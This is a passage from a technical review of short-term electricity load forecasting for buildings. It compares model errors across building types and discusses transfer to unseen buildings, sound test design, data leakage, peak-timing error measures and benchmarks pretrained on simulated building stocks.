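| NRMSE of the median forecast | 99.6% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Errors were smaller for building types with more regular loads. Supermarket load repeated most closely from week to week and had the smallest error, followed by school and then home load. Errors also varied widely within each type. The MLP's error was 12% for one supermarket and 32% for another, and 15.5% for one school and 43% for another, so some schools were easier to forecast than some supermarkets. For homes, the nearest-neighbour error spanned at least 66% to 156%.

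At first sight, machine learning helped all three classes by a similar amount. The best individual method reduced the baseline's error by 29% for homes, 24% for schools and 35% for supermarkets. But last week's load is a very poor forecast for a home. If a load has variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation $\rho$ with its own value a week earlier, repeating last week gives a mean squared error of

$$2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2.$$

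For homes, with $\rho=0.22$, the baseline's mean squared error is $1.56\,\sigma^2$, which is worse than the $\sigma^2$ from always predicting the home's average load. Reducing the baseline's RMSE by 29% lowers the mean squared error to about $0.79\,\sigma^2$, so the forecast explains about 21% of the variance in a home's load. The same calculation gives 74% for schools and 87% for supermarkets. These figures are rough because the correlations are averages over whole classes and the test days were not a random sample, but the difference between homes and the other two is too large to be explained by these limitations.

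The choice of method was also less clear for homes. Support vector regression, ARIMA (a classical statistical method) and linear regression came close to nearest-neighbour regression, while the neural networks did worse. Nearest-neighbour regression may have beaten the neural networks because it averages similar past moments, which produces a smooth forecast and avoids the double penalty for putting a peak in the wrong hour. The LSTM was particularly weak on these homes, yet in the Canadian houses it had the second-lowest SMAPE every time. So even if the best method varies between classes, a ranking from one set of homes may not hold for another.

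Public holidays caused the largest errors for schools and supermarkets. The researchers suggest treating holidays like Sundays in the inputs, which would help the models use what they have learned about closed buildings.

The researchers also added up the loads in each class and forecast the totals. Compared with the average for single buildings, the relative error fell by 74% for homes, 53% for supermarkets and 43% for schools. If the buildings in a class were equally large and their errors independent, adding up 19 or 20 of them would reduce the relative error by 77% or 78%, which is close to the result for homes. By the formula for grouped consumers, $\sqrt{s^2/N+t^2}$, shared errors would account for about 2% of a single home's squared error, 18% of a supermarket's and 29% of a school's. Schools and supermarkets close on public holidays, which would make the forecasts within each class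 fail on the same days. The calculation is again approximate, because the buildings differ in size and the researchers trained new models on the totals.

### Different uses within one university

In Danish and Grolinger's comparison, the office was the easiest building to forecast. In *AI-driven Short-term Load Forecasting Enhanced by Clustering in Multi-type University Buildings*, by contrast, Hu, Lo and Hsieh (2025) got their most accurate forecasts for teaching and research buildings, which had consistent load patterns. Their forecasts were less accurate for offices and mixed-use buildings, whose patterns varied more.

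Hu and colleagues measured accuracy with $R^2$, the share of a load's variance that the forecast explains. Unlike SMAPE, $R^2$ depends on how large the error is relative to the load's variation, so a building with a steady load can have a small percentage error but a low $R^2$. This may explain some of the disagreement. "Office" probably also covers quite different buildings, from a single company with fixed hours to a university block with several departments.

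The method combines K-means clustering, which groups similar data patterns, with a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the past load forwards and backwards. It needs no weather data or other covariates. In normal operation, adding the clustering raised the average $R^2$ by 3.65% and reduced its standard deviation by 55.19%, which suggests that it mostly helped buildings with poor forecasts.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, clustering raised the average $R^2$ by 4.90% and reduced the standard deviation by 62.41%. Clustering therefore helped somewhat more when campus life was disrupted, but these figures compare the method with and without clustering, so they don't show how accuracy changed from normal times. Hu and colleagues found that the model had trouble with abrupt changes in how the buildings operated, and they call for methods that adapt. Training a model on a building's own past data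 does not protect it from distribution shift if people change how they use the building.

If loads with different patterns suit different models, forecasting each part of a mixed-use building separately might help. Eser, Suriyah and Leibfried, in *Load Forecasting for an Industrial Building with Aggregated and Disaggregated Load*, tested this idea at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. Their building contains offices, lecture rooms, laboratories and industrial equipment, and its hourly load ranges from about 5 kW to more than 43 kW.

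They measured 35 separate feeders, the circuits that supply parts of the building, and used the similarity of their load patterns to sort them into four categories:

- nine office feeders, with clear peaks on workdays;
- eight laboratory feeders, whose load depends on irregular experiments;
- six industrial feeders, including air compressors and climate chambers;
- twelve feeders with an average load below 25 watts, many of them for broken or rarely used equipment.

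Eser and colleagues used an LSTM to forecast the next 24 hours of load from past load alone. Their direct approach used one model to forecast the building's total. Their disaggregated approach used four models, each forecasting one category, and added up the results. They also compared the two approaches within each category, forecasting its total directly or adding up forecasts for its individual feeders. They trained on the latest 90 or 365 days, moved the training window forward each day, and tested on 30 days in spring and 30 in autumn.

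For the whole building, the direct forecast had the lower mean absolute error in three of the four combinations of season and training length. The disaggregated forecast had the lower error in the other, 90 days of training in spring, but by less than 1%, and it took about four times as much computing. Splitting the load within the categories also made most forecasts worse. The laboratories were the worst case, with an error 20 times as high when forecasts for separate feeders were added up as when the category was forecast directly. The main exception was the low-load category in autumn, where the separate forecasts had a 43% lower error. Eser and colleagues explain that these devices switch on and off independently and rarely, so adding them together barely smooths the load, and each device's pattern is simple.

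A few feeders caused most of the forecasting difficulty. The worst was a climate chamber that drew up to 16 kW but ran only twice in 365 days, both times during the autumn test. It was easy to forecast in the spring test because it stayed off throughout. Past load alone contains almost no information about when someone will next switch the chamber on, though a booking calendar might.

The training objective may also have made splitting less accurate. These LSTMs minimised the mean absolute error, for which the best forecast is the median, and the sum of the devices' medians can differ from the median of their total. Suppose that twelve devices each run independently 10% of the time and draw 1 kW when running. The best forecast for each device is 0 kW, so the forecasts sum to 0 kW. But at least one device is running 72% of the time, and the median of the total is 1 kW. Minimising squared error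 would avoid this mismatch, because the best forecast would then be the mean, and the devices' means sum to the mean of the total. The choice of objective can't explain all the results, since splitting did best with this sort of rarely used equipment.

A longer training record usually helped, but for the low-load category in spring, training on 365 days of data gave more than twice the error of training on 90. Only the most recent 90 days contained a pattern specific to that spring. Eser and colleagues interpret this as a failure of the training data to represent the test period, even though all of it came from the same building.

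### What refitting leaves untested

Danish and Grolinger ask whether a single forecasting model can adapt to many kinds of consumers, and they present KARN's results as evidence that it can. "Single model" here means a single design, which they trained from scratch ten times, once for each building. Each trained network forecast only its own building. The results support using the same design for an office and a home, but they don't show how well a network trained on the office would forecast the home's load. Danish and Grolinger leave transfer learning to future work.

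The German comparison comes slightly closer to a test of transfer. The researchers selected each method's inputs on two buildings per class, tuned its other settings on one, and used those choices for the whole class, but they still trained each model on its own building. This mostly worked, except that linear regression in schools had an NRMSE of 44%, worse than repeating last week's load. The researchers attribute this to a poor selection of inputs. Inputs that looked good for two schools were apparently bad for many of the others, even with each model trained on its own school.

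Some forecasters fit one model to a whole class of consumers instead of one to each building. *Short-Term Power Demand Forecasting for Diverse Consumer Types to Enhance Grid Planning* (2025) describes separate models for industrial, commercial and residential consumers, each with its own calendar, weather and socio-economic inputs. This could avoid applying patterns learned from one class to another, but whether the industrial model works for a new factory still depends on how similar factories are.

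The published errors also cannot be combined into a reliable ranking of methods. Xing and Kaheh (2026), in *Fair Benchmarking in Short‐Term Load Forecasting*, warn that differences in data preparation often distort such comparisons. The German researchers, for example, replaced outliers with interpolated values and set a looser outlier threshold for homes than for schools and supermarkets. They also forecast quarter-hourly loads, which fluctuate more than the hourly loads that Danish and Grolinger used.

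Larger datasets should improve the rankings. *A cross-dimensional analysis of data-driven short-term load forecasting methods* (Li, Heleno and colleagues, 2025) uses large-scale smart-meter data, and *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting* (2026) examines whether some models suit particular population groups, defined by who lives where. But testing transfer requires buildings held out of training, however many meters the dataset covers.

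Local models do provide an estimate of how well a building can be forecast at all, which a test of transfer needs. The lowest error achieved so far is an upper estimate of the irreducible error, since a perfect model could only do better. At House 2, KARN had an RMSE of 0.50 and the LSTM 0.82. The squared errors are 0.25 and 0.67, so at least 63% of the LSTM's squared error on those test days was avoidable with the same inputs. Testing only the LSTM would have made the house seem much harder to forecast than it is.

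If someone tested the office's network at the clinic, they would compare its error with the RMSE of 12.84 that KARN reached after training on the clinic's own data.

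## What tests on a few buildings can and cannot show

Testing the office's network at the clinic would measure transfer, but only between one office and one clinic. To learn whether models trained on offices generally work in clinics, a researcher needs data from many of each and has to choose carefully which data to keep out of training.

### Choosing what to hold out

| Data held out of training | What a good result supports |
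|---|---|
| Later weeks of the same buildings | The model can forecast these buildings while people keep using them in the same way |
| Other buildings of the same class | The model can forecast a new building of a class it has trained on |
| A whole class | The model can forecast a kind of consumer it has never trained on |
| A whole region | The model copes with different weather, tariffs, holidays and building standards |

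Most tests use only later data from the buildings the model was trained on. Emami and colleagues describe the usual practice as training on several years of a building's data and testing on one further year. A model can do well on such a test by learning patterns of electricity use that no other building shares.

A test can combine these splits. Held-out homes in the same city and year as the training homes have the same weather and public holidays, so a stricter test would also use a later year. But if too many things change at once, nobody can tell which one caused a failure. In *Uncertainty-Aware Transfer Learning for Cross-Building Energy Forecasting* (2026), for example, the single target differed from the source in country, climate, building type and energy systems.

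Regions are the hardest to hold out for testing. Emami and colleagues acknowledge that even their large collection mainly represents the northwestern hemisphere. A test on one held-out region provides only one example of a new region, however many buildings that region contains.

### A test on unseen homes in London

Mehdipour Pirbazari, Farmanbar and colleagues (2020), in *Short-Term Load Forecasting Using Smart Meter Data*, ran an early test on homes not used in training. They used hourly data from 2013 to train four kinds of model on up to 45 London homes, choose the settings on 15 others and test the models on a further 15. The models forecast one hour ahead from the previous six hours of load, without weather or calendar inputs.

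One of their measures, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), divides the model's error by the error from repeating the previous hour's load:

$$\text{MASE}=\text{MAE}\times\frac{N-1}{|y_2-y_1|+|y_3-y_2|+\dots+|y_N-y_{N-1}|}.$$

A MASE below 1 means that the model beat this simple persistence forecast.

| Model | MAE (kWh) | MASE | Error in daily peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector regression | 0.24 | 1.12 | 19.6% |
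| Boosted trees | 0.23 | 1.06 | 17.9% |
| Simple neural network | 0.22 | 1.01 | 18.7% |
| LSTM | 0.21 | 0.98 | 17.8% |

Only the LSTM beat the persistence forecast, by 2%. Its MASE had a standard deviation of 0.07 across homes, so the average over 15 homes has a standard error of about 0.02, which is as large as the LSTM's improvement.

The peak errors are no more impressive, because they compare each day's highest load with that day's highest forecast, even if the two fall at different hours. A forecast that simply repeated the previous hour's load would reproduce almost every peak at its full height, one hour late, so its error on this measure would be close to zero.

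Mehdipour Pirbazari and colleagues conclude that the models generalise satisfactorily. The small spread suggests that the LSTM didn't fail badly on any of the test homes. But the researchers trained no models on the test homes' own data, so we can't tell how much of the error came from transfer and how much was irreducible.

One of the five social groups from which the researchers drew homes shows a hint of transfer loss. Its homes used the least electricity, with the smallest swings, yet were difficult to forecast. The researchers suggest this is because the models had trained mostly on homes with higher use. That is plausible, but the group had only three test homes.

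### Counting buildings instead of hours

The 15 test homes supplied about 131,000 hourly readings. Readings from the same home reflect the same occupants and appliances, so the number of homes matters more than the number of readings for a claim about homes in general.

Suppose that a model's error varies between buildings with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, and from week to week within a building with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. If the weeks are independent, the average error over $B$ buildings and $K$ weeks has a standard error of

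$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{B}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{BK}}.$$

If forecast error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points both between buildings and between weeks within a building, testing 10 buildings for one week gives an average error with a standard error of 4.5 points. Extending the test to a year only reduces the standard error to 3.2 points, because the differences between buildings remain. Testing 100 buildings for one week reduces it to 1.4 points with less than a fifth of the data used in the year-long test, but would miss most holidays and seasons.

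Some studies test on very few buildings and very few hours. *An End-to-end Building Load Forecasting Framework with Patch-based Information Fusion Network* (2026) assessed generalisation across building types using one college dormitory and one office, with 100 test hours from each. If those hours came at the end of the year's record, they covered the last four days of December, when a dormitory may be almost empty.

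Small numbers also make it hard to decide which of two models is better. Suppose that two models are equally good, so that each has an even chance of winning on any building. The probability that one particular model wins on at least 7 of 10 buildings is

$$\frac{\binom{10}{7}+\binom{10}{8}+\binom{10}{9}+\binom{10}{10}}{2^{10}}=\frac{176}{1024}\approx 0.17.$$

This calculation is a one-sided sign test. A result that would happen by luck one time in six is weak evidence, and only 9 or more wins out of 10 would bring the probability below 5%. With 70 wins out of 100, the same share, the probability would be about 0.004%. KARN's seven wins in ten are stronger evidence than the first calculation implies, because KARN had to beat three rivals each time.

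A perfect record can also be less reassuring than it looks. If a model fails on a share $p$ of all buildings, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independently sampled buildings is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a forecasting method succeeds in every building tested, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 95% for one building, about 26% for 10 and about 3% for 100. One success in a factory is therefore almost no evidence that the method will work in other factories. Ten buildings on one campus provide less evidence than ten independent ones, since they share a calendar, a climate and often a maintenance team.

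### How many buildings studies use

Miller (2019), in *More buildings make more generalizable models*, reviewed a selection of papers on long-term energy prediction and found that most of the models were each based on a single building. Miller then tested standard regression methods on 482 non-residential buildings. Several methods worked well on about two-thirds of them, but more than a third had poor results, especially primary schools. Laboratories were the easiest class to predict, so a study of laboratories alone would have made the methods look much more accurate. These models predicted months of load from weather and calendar data, so their errors don't show how large the errors in day-ahead forecasts would be.

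Hu, Stephen and colleagues (2023) write in *Impacts of building load dispersion level on its load forecasting accuracy* that most studies of machine learning for buildings used one or a few buildings over short periods. They compared 11 models on nine weeks of data from 56 British non-domestic buildings.

Many studies also share the same data. Of the 221 papers on low-voltage forecasting that Haben and colleagues reviewed in 2021, only 52 used any openly available data, and 22 of those used the same Irish smart-meter trial. Most homes in that trial had three or four bedrooms, and some were on experimental tariffs. Any agreement among those 22 papers is not independent confirmation, because they all draw on the same trial. The reviewers also couldn't identify the forecast horizon in 80 of the 221 papers.

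Hopf, Hartstang and Staake (2023), in *Meta-Regression Analysis of Errors in Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting*, combined the results of 421 models from 59 studies. After allowing for differences between studies, they estimated that percentage errors were about 25 points higher for individual consumers than for whole power systems. Their "individual" category includes both homes and other buildings, so it can't show how consumer classes differ.

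Meta-analyses normally give more weight to studies with more precise results, but most forecasting studies didn't report how much their errors varied. Hopf and colleagues instead weighted each study by its number of days multiplied by its number of meters. By that measure, a year of data from one meter counts as much as one day from each of 365 meters, even though one meter provides no information about how consumers differ.

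### How a test can make a model look too good

Testing on more buildings won't help if the test gives the model information it wouldn't have in use. This is called data leakage, and a common cause is overlap between training and test windows. Suppose a researcher cuts a year of readings into windows of 168 context hours and 24 target hours, starts a new window every hour, and assigns the windows to training or testing at random. Each test window shares 23 of its 24 target hours with each of the windows on either side, and most of those neighbours are in the training set, so a flexible model can partly memorise the answers.

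If the training data include readings that the model is later tested on, the measured error is too low, especially for large models. In a transfer test, this leak would help a local model but not one trained elsewhere, so the transfer loss would look larger than it is. Splitting the data by date prevents this, provided that every training window ends before the first test target. The input for a test forecast can still include readings from the training period, because a forecaster would have them in practice.

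Pretraining can cause the same problem on a larger scale. If a foundation model was trained on the test series, its forecast isn't zero-shot, and the comparison favours it over local models. The risk is greatest with popular public datasets such as the Irish trial. Training on other meters in the same region over the same dates can also leak information about an unusual week if the model receives the date as an input.

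Using observed instead of forecast weather, as Hertel and colleagues did for two of their datasets, also makes the measured error too low. The bias is largest for electrically heated or cooled buildings and grows with the forecast horizon.

Tests also tend to assume that meter readings arrive immediately. The London models need the last six hours of load, which a utility that collects readings once a day wouldn't have. Ignoring this delay understates the error of any method that depends on recent load. A forecast that repeats last week's load would be unaffected, so a realistic delay could reduce or reverse a model's lead over it.

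Excluding difficult buildings usually lowers the error too. Mehdipour Pirbazari and colleagues started with 347 homes and kept the 220 that had less than a week of missing records. They then removed homes with flat, very high, very low or long-interrupted use, which left 180, and drew their 75 from these. Their results therefore describe homes that pass such filters, about half of the original group. Not every exclusion lowers the error, since a home with perfectly flat use would have been easy to forecast.

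Without a simple baseline, readers can't tell how much of a model's accuracy comes from the regularity of the load. In *Literature review for large-scale load forecasting with large volume of smart-meter data*, Nguyen, Potenciano Menci and Delgado Fernandez found that only one of 24 articles included a simple prediction such as an average. Such baselines can be hard to beat. On the 56 British buildings, Hu and colleagues found that repeating the load from the same day of the previous week was nearly as accurate as some machine-learning models.

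### Peaks forecast at the wrong hour

For single homes, the choice of error measure can decide which forecast scores better. A forecast that places a daily spike of height $a$ an hour late is penalized twice (the double-penalty effect), for a total squared error of $2a^2$, while a flat forecast that misses the spike has an error of only $a^2$. If the forecaster has a probability $q$ of choosing the right hour, predicting the spike gives an expected total of $2(1-q)a^2$, which is lower than the flat forecast's error only if $q$ is above one half.

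A model trained to minimise squared error learns to spread out a spike whose timing is uncertain. If a spike of height $a$ is equally likely in any of four hours, the best forecast is $a/4$ in each hour, with a total squared error of $0.75a^2$. Forecasting the full spike in just one of those hours gives an expected total of $1.5a^2$. The smooth forecast is correct as an average, but a battery controller using it would get no warning of the full peak.

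The double penalty also makes some baselines too easy to beat. A forecast that repeats yesterday's load also repeats its spikes, so a model can beat it on homes just by predicting a smoother curve. The previous-hour baseline in the London test has the same weakness, which makes the models' failure to beat it more disappointing.

Haben, Ward and colleagues (2014), in *A new error measure for forecasts*, proposed an adjusted error that allows small mistakes in timing. Before comparing the forecast with the actual load, a computer reorders the forecast values to make the error as small as possible, but may not move any value by more than $w$ time steps. If $P$ is such a reordering, the adjusted error is

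$$E_p^{w}=\min_P\left(\sum_i\big|(P\hat y)_i-y_i\big|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

The error measure used $p=4$, which penalises missed peaks more heavily than RMSE does. If a forecast puts a 19:00 peak at 18:00 but is otherwise right, allowing its values to shift by one hour reduces the error to zero. The error of a flat forecast stays the same, because reordering identical values changes nothing.

The researchers tried the measure on 600 British homes with half-hourly data, allowing shifts of up to an hour and a half. One forecast copied the previous week, and another averaged past weeks after lining up their peaks.

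| Homes where the forecast beat a flat one | Ordinary error | Adjusted error |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the previous week | 105 | 375 |
| Average with peaks lined up | 360 | 568 |

Part of this improvement is automatic, since reordering can only help a forecast that isn't flat. The averaging method also has an advantage, because it uses the same kind of reordering to line up the peaks. Haben and colleagues measured how far the forecast values had to move to check whether the matches were meaningful. In the most erratic of three homes they examined closely, the distance was about what random matching would give, so the lower error there probably didn't reflect skill.

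The choice of $w$ is subjective, and a large value gives even very inaccurate forecasts a small error. The best choice depends on how the forecast will be used. *Permutation-Based Residential Short-term Load Forecasting* addresses this problem for home energy management. The measure also treats early and late peaks alike, although a battery owner would rather be warned too early than too late.

The adjusted error is also not a true distance. With a limit of one hour, otherwise identical loads that peak at 18:00 and 19:00 have an error of zero, and so do loads that peak at 19:00 and 20:00, but loads that peak at 18:00 and 20:00 have an error above zero.

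### When a small study is enough

The right test for a manager who wants forecasts for one building is later weeks of data from that building, as long as they include holidays and different seasons. The manager doesn't need evidence about other buildings. A small study can also measure things that large datasets leave out, as Eser and colleagues did with the 35 feeders of their building in Karlsruhe.

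Larger studies face practical obstacles too. Household readings can reveal when people are at home, so data owners have good reason to restrict access. Haben and colleagues note that the American Pecan Street collection was once open to researchers, but later only a subset was available. Collecting data also costs money, and more data doesn't always improve forecasts. *Impact of data for forecasting on performance of model predictive control* (2024), a simulation study of building energy control using historical data, found no significant improvement in load forecasts from more than two years of training data.

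A claim about new consumers needs a broader test. A sound protocol would have these steps:

1. Define the consumers that the claim covers, and draw test buildings at random within each class. If the claim extends to new classes or regions, hold out whole classes or regions as well. Use test dates later than the training dates.
2. Choose the model's settings on a separate group of buildings, as the London study did.
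3. Supply only the information available when the forecast is due, including archived weather forecasts and realistically delayed meter readings.
4. Run several baselines on every test building, including last week's load and an average of recent days. Also train a local model on the building's earlier data, so that the comparison gives an estimate of transfer loss.
5. Report the number of buildings, the median error and its spread for each class, along with the share of buildings where the model loses to a baseline. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole buildings, not hours.
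6. For homes, add a measure that suits the forecast's purpose, such as the error in the timing and height of peaks.
7. List every excluded building with the reason, and show how the results change when as many as possible are put back.

Separate results for each class of building matter because the average error can differ from the error in every class. If a model has an error of 10% on 90 offices and 80% on 10 homes, its average error is 17%. It is also worth reporting how often each model is the most accurate, since the model with the most wins may not have the lowest average error, as happened in the benchmark by Hertel and colleagues.

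Ruling out a failure rate above 5% at 95% confidence requires testing a model on 59 buildings without a single failure. Doing that separately for four classes in each of three regions would take 708 buildings. The Building Data Genome Project 2, one of the larger public collections, has meters in 1,636 buildings, but Dhruva and colleagues point out that most of them are commercial.

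## Controlled experiments with simulated building stocks

Simulation can supply more buildings than collections of real meter data can. It also lets researchers decide how the training buildings differ from the test buildings. The largest experiments on transfer therefore train models on simulated load and test them on other simulated buildings, real ones, or both.

### How a simulator produces load

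EnergyPlus, the US Department of Energy's building simulator, calculates a building's energy use from a year of weather and a description of its walls, windows, equipment and occupants. For an electrically heated home, the core of the calculation is a heat balance. Ignoring the heat stored in the walls, it is

$$P=\frac{K\,(T_{\text{in}}-T_{\text{out}})-G}{\eta},$$

where $P$ is the heating load, $K$ is the heat lost per degree of temperature difference, $G$ is the heat gained from sunshine, people and appliances, and $\eta$ is the heat delivered per unit of electricity. Suppose that a house loses 0.2 kW per degree, gains 1 kW, and is at 20 °C when it is freezing outside. It needs 3 kW of heat. An electric heater ($\eta=1$) draws 3 kW to supply it, and a heat pump with $\eta=3$ draws 1 kW. The simulator then adds the lights and appliances, which depend on what the occupants do.

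In a simulation, a researcher can replace a home's heater and rerun the same year with the same walls, weather and occupants, so any change in load comes from the heater. Two real homes with different heaters would also differ in their residents, insulation and many other features.

The main source of simulated load is *End-Use Load Profiles for the U.S. Building Stock*, from NLR, the American national laboratory formerly called NREL. It contains about 550,000 models of homes and 350,000 of commercial buildings, sampled to represent the whole country, each with a year of energy use in 15-minute steps. The laboratory calibrated the models in more than 70 rounds of updates, using data that included readings from 2.3 million meters at 11 utilities. NLR recommends adding up at least 1,000 models to get a reliable profile of an area. At that scale, simulated homes can match a region's total load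 even if each one is more regular than a real home.

Occupants' behavior is harder to simulate than a building's physical structure. According to *Stochastic simulation of residential building occupant-driven energy use in a bottom-up model* (2021), most housing models used in industry give every home the same fixed schedule, which produces unrealistic hourly loads. The paper's method, developed for the American housing stock, instead groups people by their daily routines in a time-use survey. It then simulates each person's activities with a Markov chain, where the probability of the next activity depends on the current one. Each simulated person has one pattern for weekdays and one for weekends. Individual days still vary, but the method leaves little room for longer changes, such as a new job or a two-week absence.

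### Pretraining on 900,000 simulated buildings

*BuildingsBench* was the first large test of whether a model trained on such data can forecast the load of real buildings. Emami and colleagues assembled the 900,000 simulated buildings into a training set called Buildings-900K, which gives each building one year of load under 2018 weather and another under typical weather. They trained transformers on a billion hours of this load, about a fifteenth of the total. The inputs were past load, the calendar, the building's approximate location and whether it was a home or a commercial building.

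The test data covered 1,480 simulated buildings from four areas held out of training, along with 953 real homes and 970 real commercial buildings. One transformer forecast a bell-shaped distribution for each hour. The other divided load into 3,747 levels, called tokens, and forecast a probability for each. The table gives the median NRMSE for the largest version of each transformer, without fine-tuning.

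| | Simulated commercial | Real commercial | Simulated homes | Real homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best persistence forecast | 32.05% | 16.68% | 54.77% | 77.88% |
| Transformer, bell-shaped | 15.10% | 13.31% | 43.52% | 79.34% |
| Transformer, tokens | 12.91% | 14.46% | 44.29% | 95.34% |

The transformer that predicts a Gaussian distribution had 20% lower error than the best persistence forecast on real commercial buildings, despite never having trained on a real building. On real homes, its error was 2% higher than that of averaging the past seven days.

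Emami and colleagues conclude that simulated commercial buildings resemble their real counterparts more closely than simulated homes do. The transformer's error on commercial buildings hardly changed between simulated and real buildings. But its lead over persistence shrank from 53% to 20%, because repeating past load predicted real commercial load much better than simulated load. Some of what the model learned from the simulator was probably useless for real buildings.

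The tokens model was the better of the two on simulated commercial buildings but the worse on real ones. Removing the location input raised its error on simulated commercial buildings from 12.9% to 15.2% but barely changed its error on real ones. Emami and colleagues also noticed that a lower validation error on simulated data did not necessarily mean better forecasts for real buildings, so choosing a model by its simulated results is risky.

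The persistence forecasts roughly indicate how much of the error on real homes any model could have avoided. If a home's load at a given hour were a fixed value plus independent daily noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, copying yesterday's load would give an RMSE of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, because yesterday's noise adds to today's. Averaging the previous seven days would give $\sqrt{8/7}\,\sigma$, so the first error would be 1.32 times the second. The measured ratio was 1.26 for real homes, 1.08 for simulated homes and 1.02 for real commercial buildings, so the daily variation of real homes is close to pure noise.

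If the variation were pure noise, even a perfect forecast would have an error of $77.88/\sqrt{8/7}$, or about 73%. Irreducible error would then make up 84% of the transformer's squared error on real homes. This is a rough upper estimate, because the calculation treats median errors as if they came from one typical home, and some of the variation may be predictable from the calendar or other inputs. Still, it shows that the transformer's 79% error is not as bad as it looks.

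### What fine-tuning added

Emami and colleagues also fine-tuned the models for each building in a random sample of 100 homes and 100 commercial buildings. They trained on five months of the building's data, used a sixth month to decide when to stop, and tested the forecasts on the following six months.

| Median NRMSE | Commercial buildings | Homes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the past seven days | 16.80% | 78.54% |
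| LightGBM, trained only on the building | 16.02% | 80.07% |
| Transformer, trained only on the building | 37.21% | 92.99% |
| Transformer, pretrained on simulations | 13.03% | 79.43% |
| The same transformer after fine-tuning | 12.96% | 77.20% |

Six months of data are far too little to train a large transformer from scratch, so LightGBM is the more informative local model. The transformer pretrained on simulations had slightly lower error than LightGBM on homes and clearly lower error on commercial buildings. Its high error on homes is therefore unlikely to come mostly from failed transfer, since a strong local model did no better there.

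Fine-tuning still lowered the squared error by between 5% and 6% on homes and by about 1% on commercial buildings. It improved the forecasts for 68% of the homes and 71% of the commercial buildings. Updating only the model's last layer improved the forecasts for just 36% of the homes. Emami and colleagues suggest that the whole network may need adjusting to counter negative transfer from the simulated data.

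In June 2024 the benchmark's leaderboard still listed only the baselines that Emami and colleagues had run themselves. Transformers that predict a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution were ahead on commercial buildings, and the seven-day average was ahead on homes. On its page for the benchmark, the laboratory now presents it as a test for foundation models.

### More buildings, or more kinds of building

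Emami and colleagues trained their medium-sized transformers on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and all 900,000 simulated buildings. On real commercial buildings, the error fell roughly as a power law, $aN^{-b}$, where $N$ is the number of training buildings, so each tenfold increase in $N$ removed about the same fraction of the remaining error. On real homes, the error stayed roughly constant, apart from one model trained on the smallest set.

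Emami and colleagues attribute the flat result for homes to the larger difference between simulated and real homes. This agrees with the theory that more data of the same kind reduces only learning error.

Network size is another possible explanation. According to the leaderboard, the small, medium and large transformers that predict a bell-shaped distribution had errors of 102.3%, 92.6% and 79.3% on real homes. On commercial buildings, all three had errors between 13.2% and 14.0%. The medium model, which was used to test the number of buildings, was 13 percentage points worse on homes than the large one. Emami and colleagues suggest that a smaller network may struggle to learn homes and commercial buildings together. This experiment doesn't show whether the large model would have gained from more simulated homes.

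Larger training sets showed a similar benefit with real buildings. *Transfer Learning on Transformers for Building Energy Consumption Forecasting* (2024) compared models trained on separate collections of buildings and tested them on the other collections. The average MAE on rescaled load was 0.370 for models trained on more than 70 buildings and 0.497 for those trained on fewer than 10. But the collections differed in more than size. One had no weather data, and the model trained on it did consistently worse than the others. Pooling collections lowered the average error from 0.437 to 0.367, but it increased both the number of buildings and their variety.

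In *From RNNs to Foundation Models*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2024) built two training sets, each with 592 simulated commercial buildings in Illinois and the same year of weather. One set contained all 14 available building types and the other only warehouses. They trained seven kinds of model from scratch on each set and tested them on the same buildings, using the last tenth of the year.

For forecasts up to 24 hours ahead, four of the seven models had a higher squared error, relative to the variance of the load, on the mixed set than on warehouses, and three had a lower one. This error rose from 0.053 on warehouses to 0.064 on the mixed set for TimesNet, which rearranges a series into a grid to expose its cycles. It fell from 0.117 to 0.064 for PatchTST, a transformer that processes the load in short segments. Six of the seven models had a lower absolute error on the mixed set.

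Bose and colleagues conclude that variety among buildings affects accuracy and that architecture matters more than the number of parameters. The second point is well supported, but the first is hard to interpret because they tested each model on the same kind of buildings it had trained on. If warehouses are harder to forecast than the average building, models will score better on the mixed set regardless of what they learned from it. Testing both versions of each model on the same warehouses would have shown whether training on schools and offices helps or harms a warehouse forecast.

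### Moving between states, climates, walls and heaters

*RESCAST-100K* tests transfer between groups of simulated homes more directly. Dhruva and colleagues divided their roughly 100,000 homes in four ways: by group of states, climate zone, wall construction and type of electric heating. For each division, they trained a model on 400 homes from one group and tested it on 100 homes from each of the others, using every group in turn as the source. The models forecast the next day's load from four days of load in 15-minute steps, along with weather, thermostat settings and each home's fixed attributes.

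All this information is rarely available for real homes, so Dhruva and colleagues trained versions of the models that can handle missing inputs. During training, they hid each weather variable with a probability of 60%, and the thermostat settings and most of the home's attributes with a probability of 90%.

The table compares these models' average NRMSE for total load across the four kinds of shift. The first column of results is for models tested on the same homes they were trained on, which came from 13 states and Puerto Rico.

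| Model | Same homes | New states | New climate | New walls | New heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMixer | 43.5% | 42.9% | 44.4% | 45.0% | 45.2% |
| TimeXer | 42.1% | 43.6% | 47.9% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
| LSTM | 46.8% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 48.1% | 46.5% |
| Transformer | 48.5% | 49.8% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 48.5% |

How much accuracy is lost under a shift depends on the model as well as on the buildings. TSMixer, a fairly simple network that alternately combines information across time steps and across input variables, had an error at most 1.8 points higher under a shift than on familiar homes. TimeXer, a transformer that handles past load separately from the other inputs, was the most accurate on familiar homes, but its error rose by about six points when the climate, walls or heating changed. Changing the walls raised squared error by about 31% for TimeXer and 7% for TSMixer.

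The first column is an imperfect control because its homes are a different mixture from those in the other columns. TSMixer did slightly better in new states than on familiar homes, presumably because the test homes in those states were easier to forecast. A better control would train a model on 400 homes in one climate zone and test it on 100 other homes in the same zone. The averages can also hide poor results for particular pairs of climates, such as when a model trained in a hot, humid climate is used in a very cold one.

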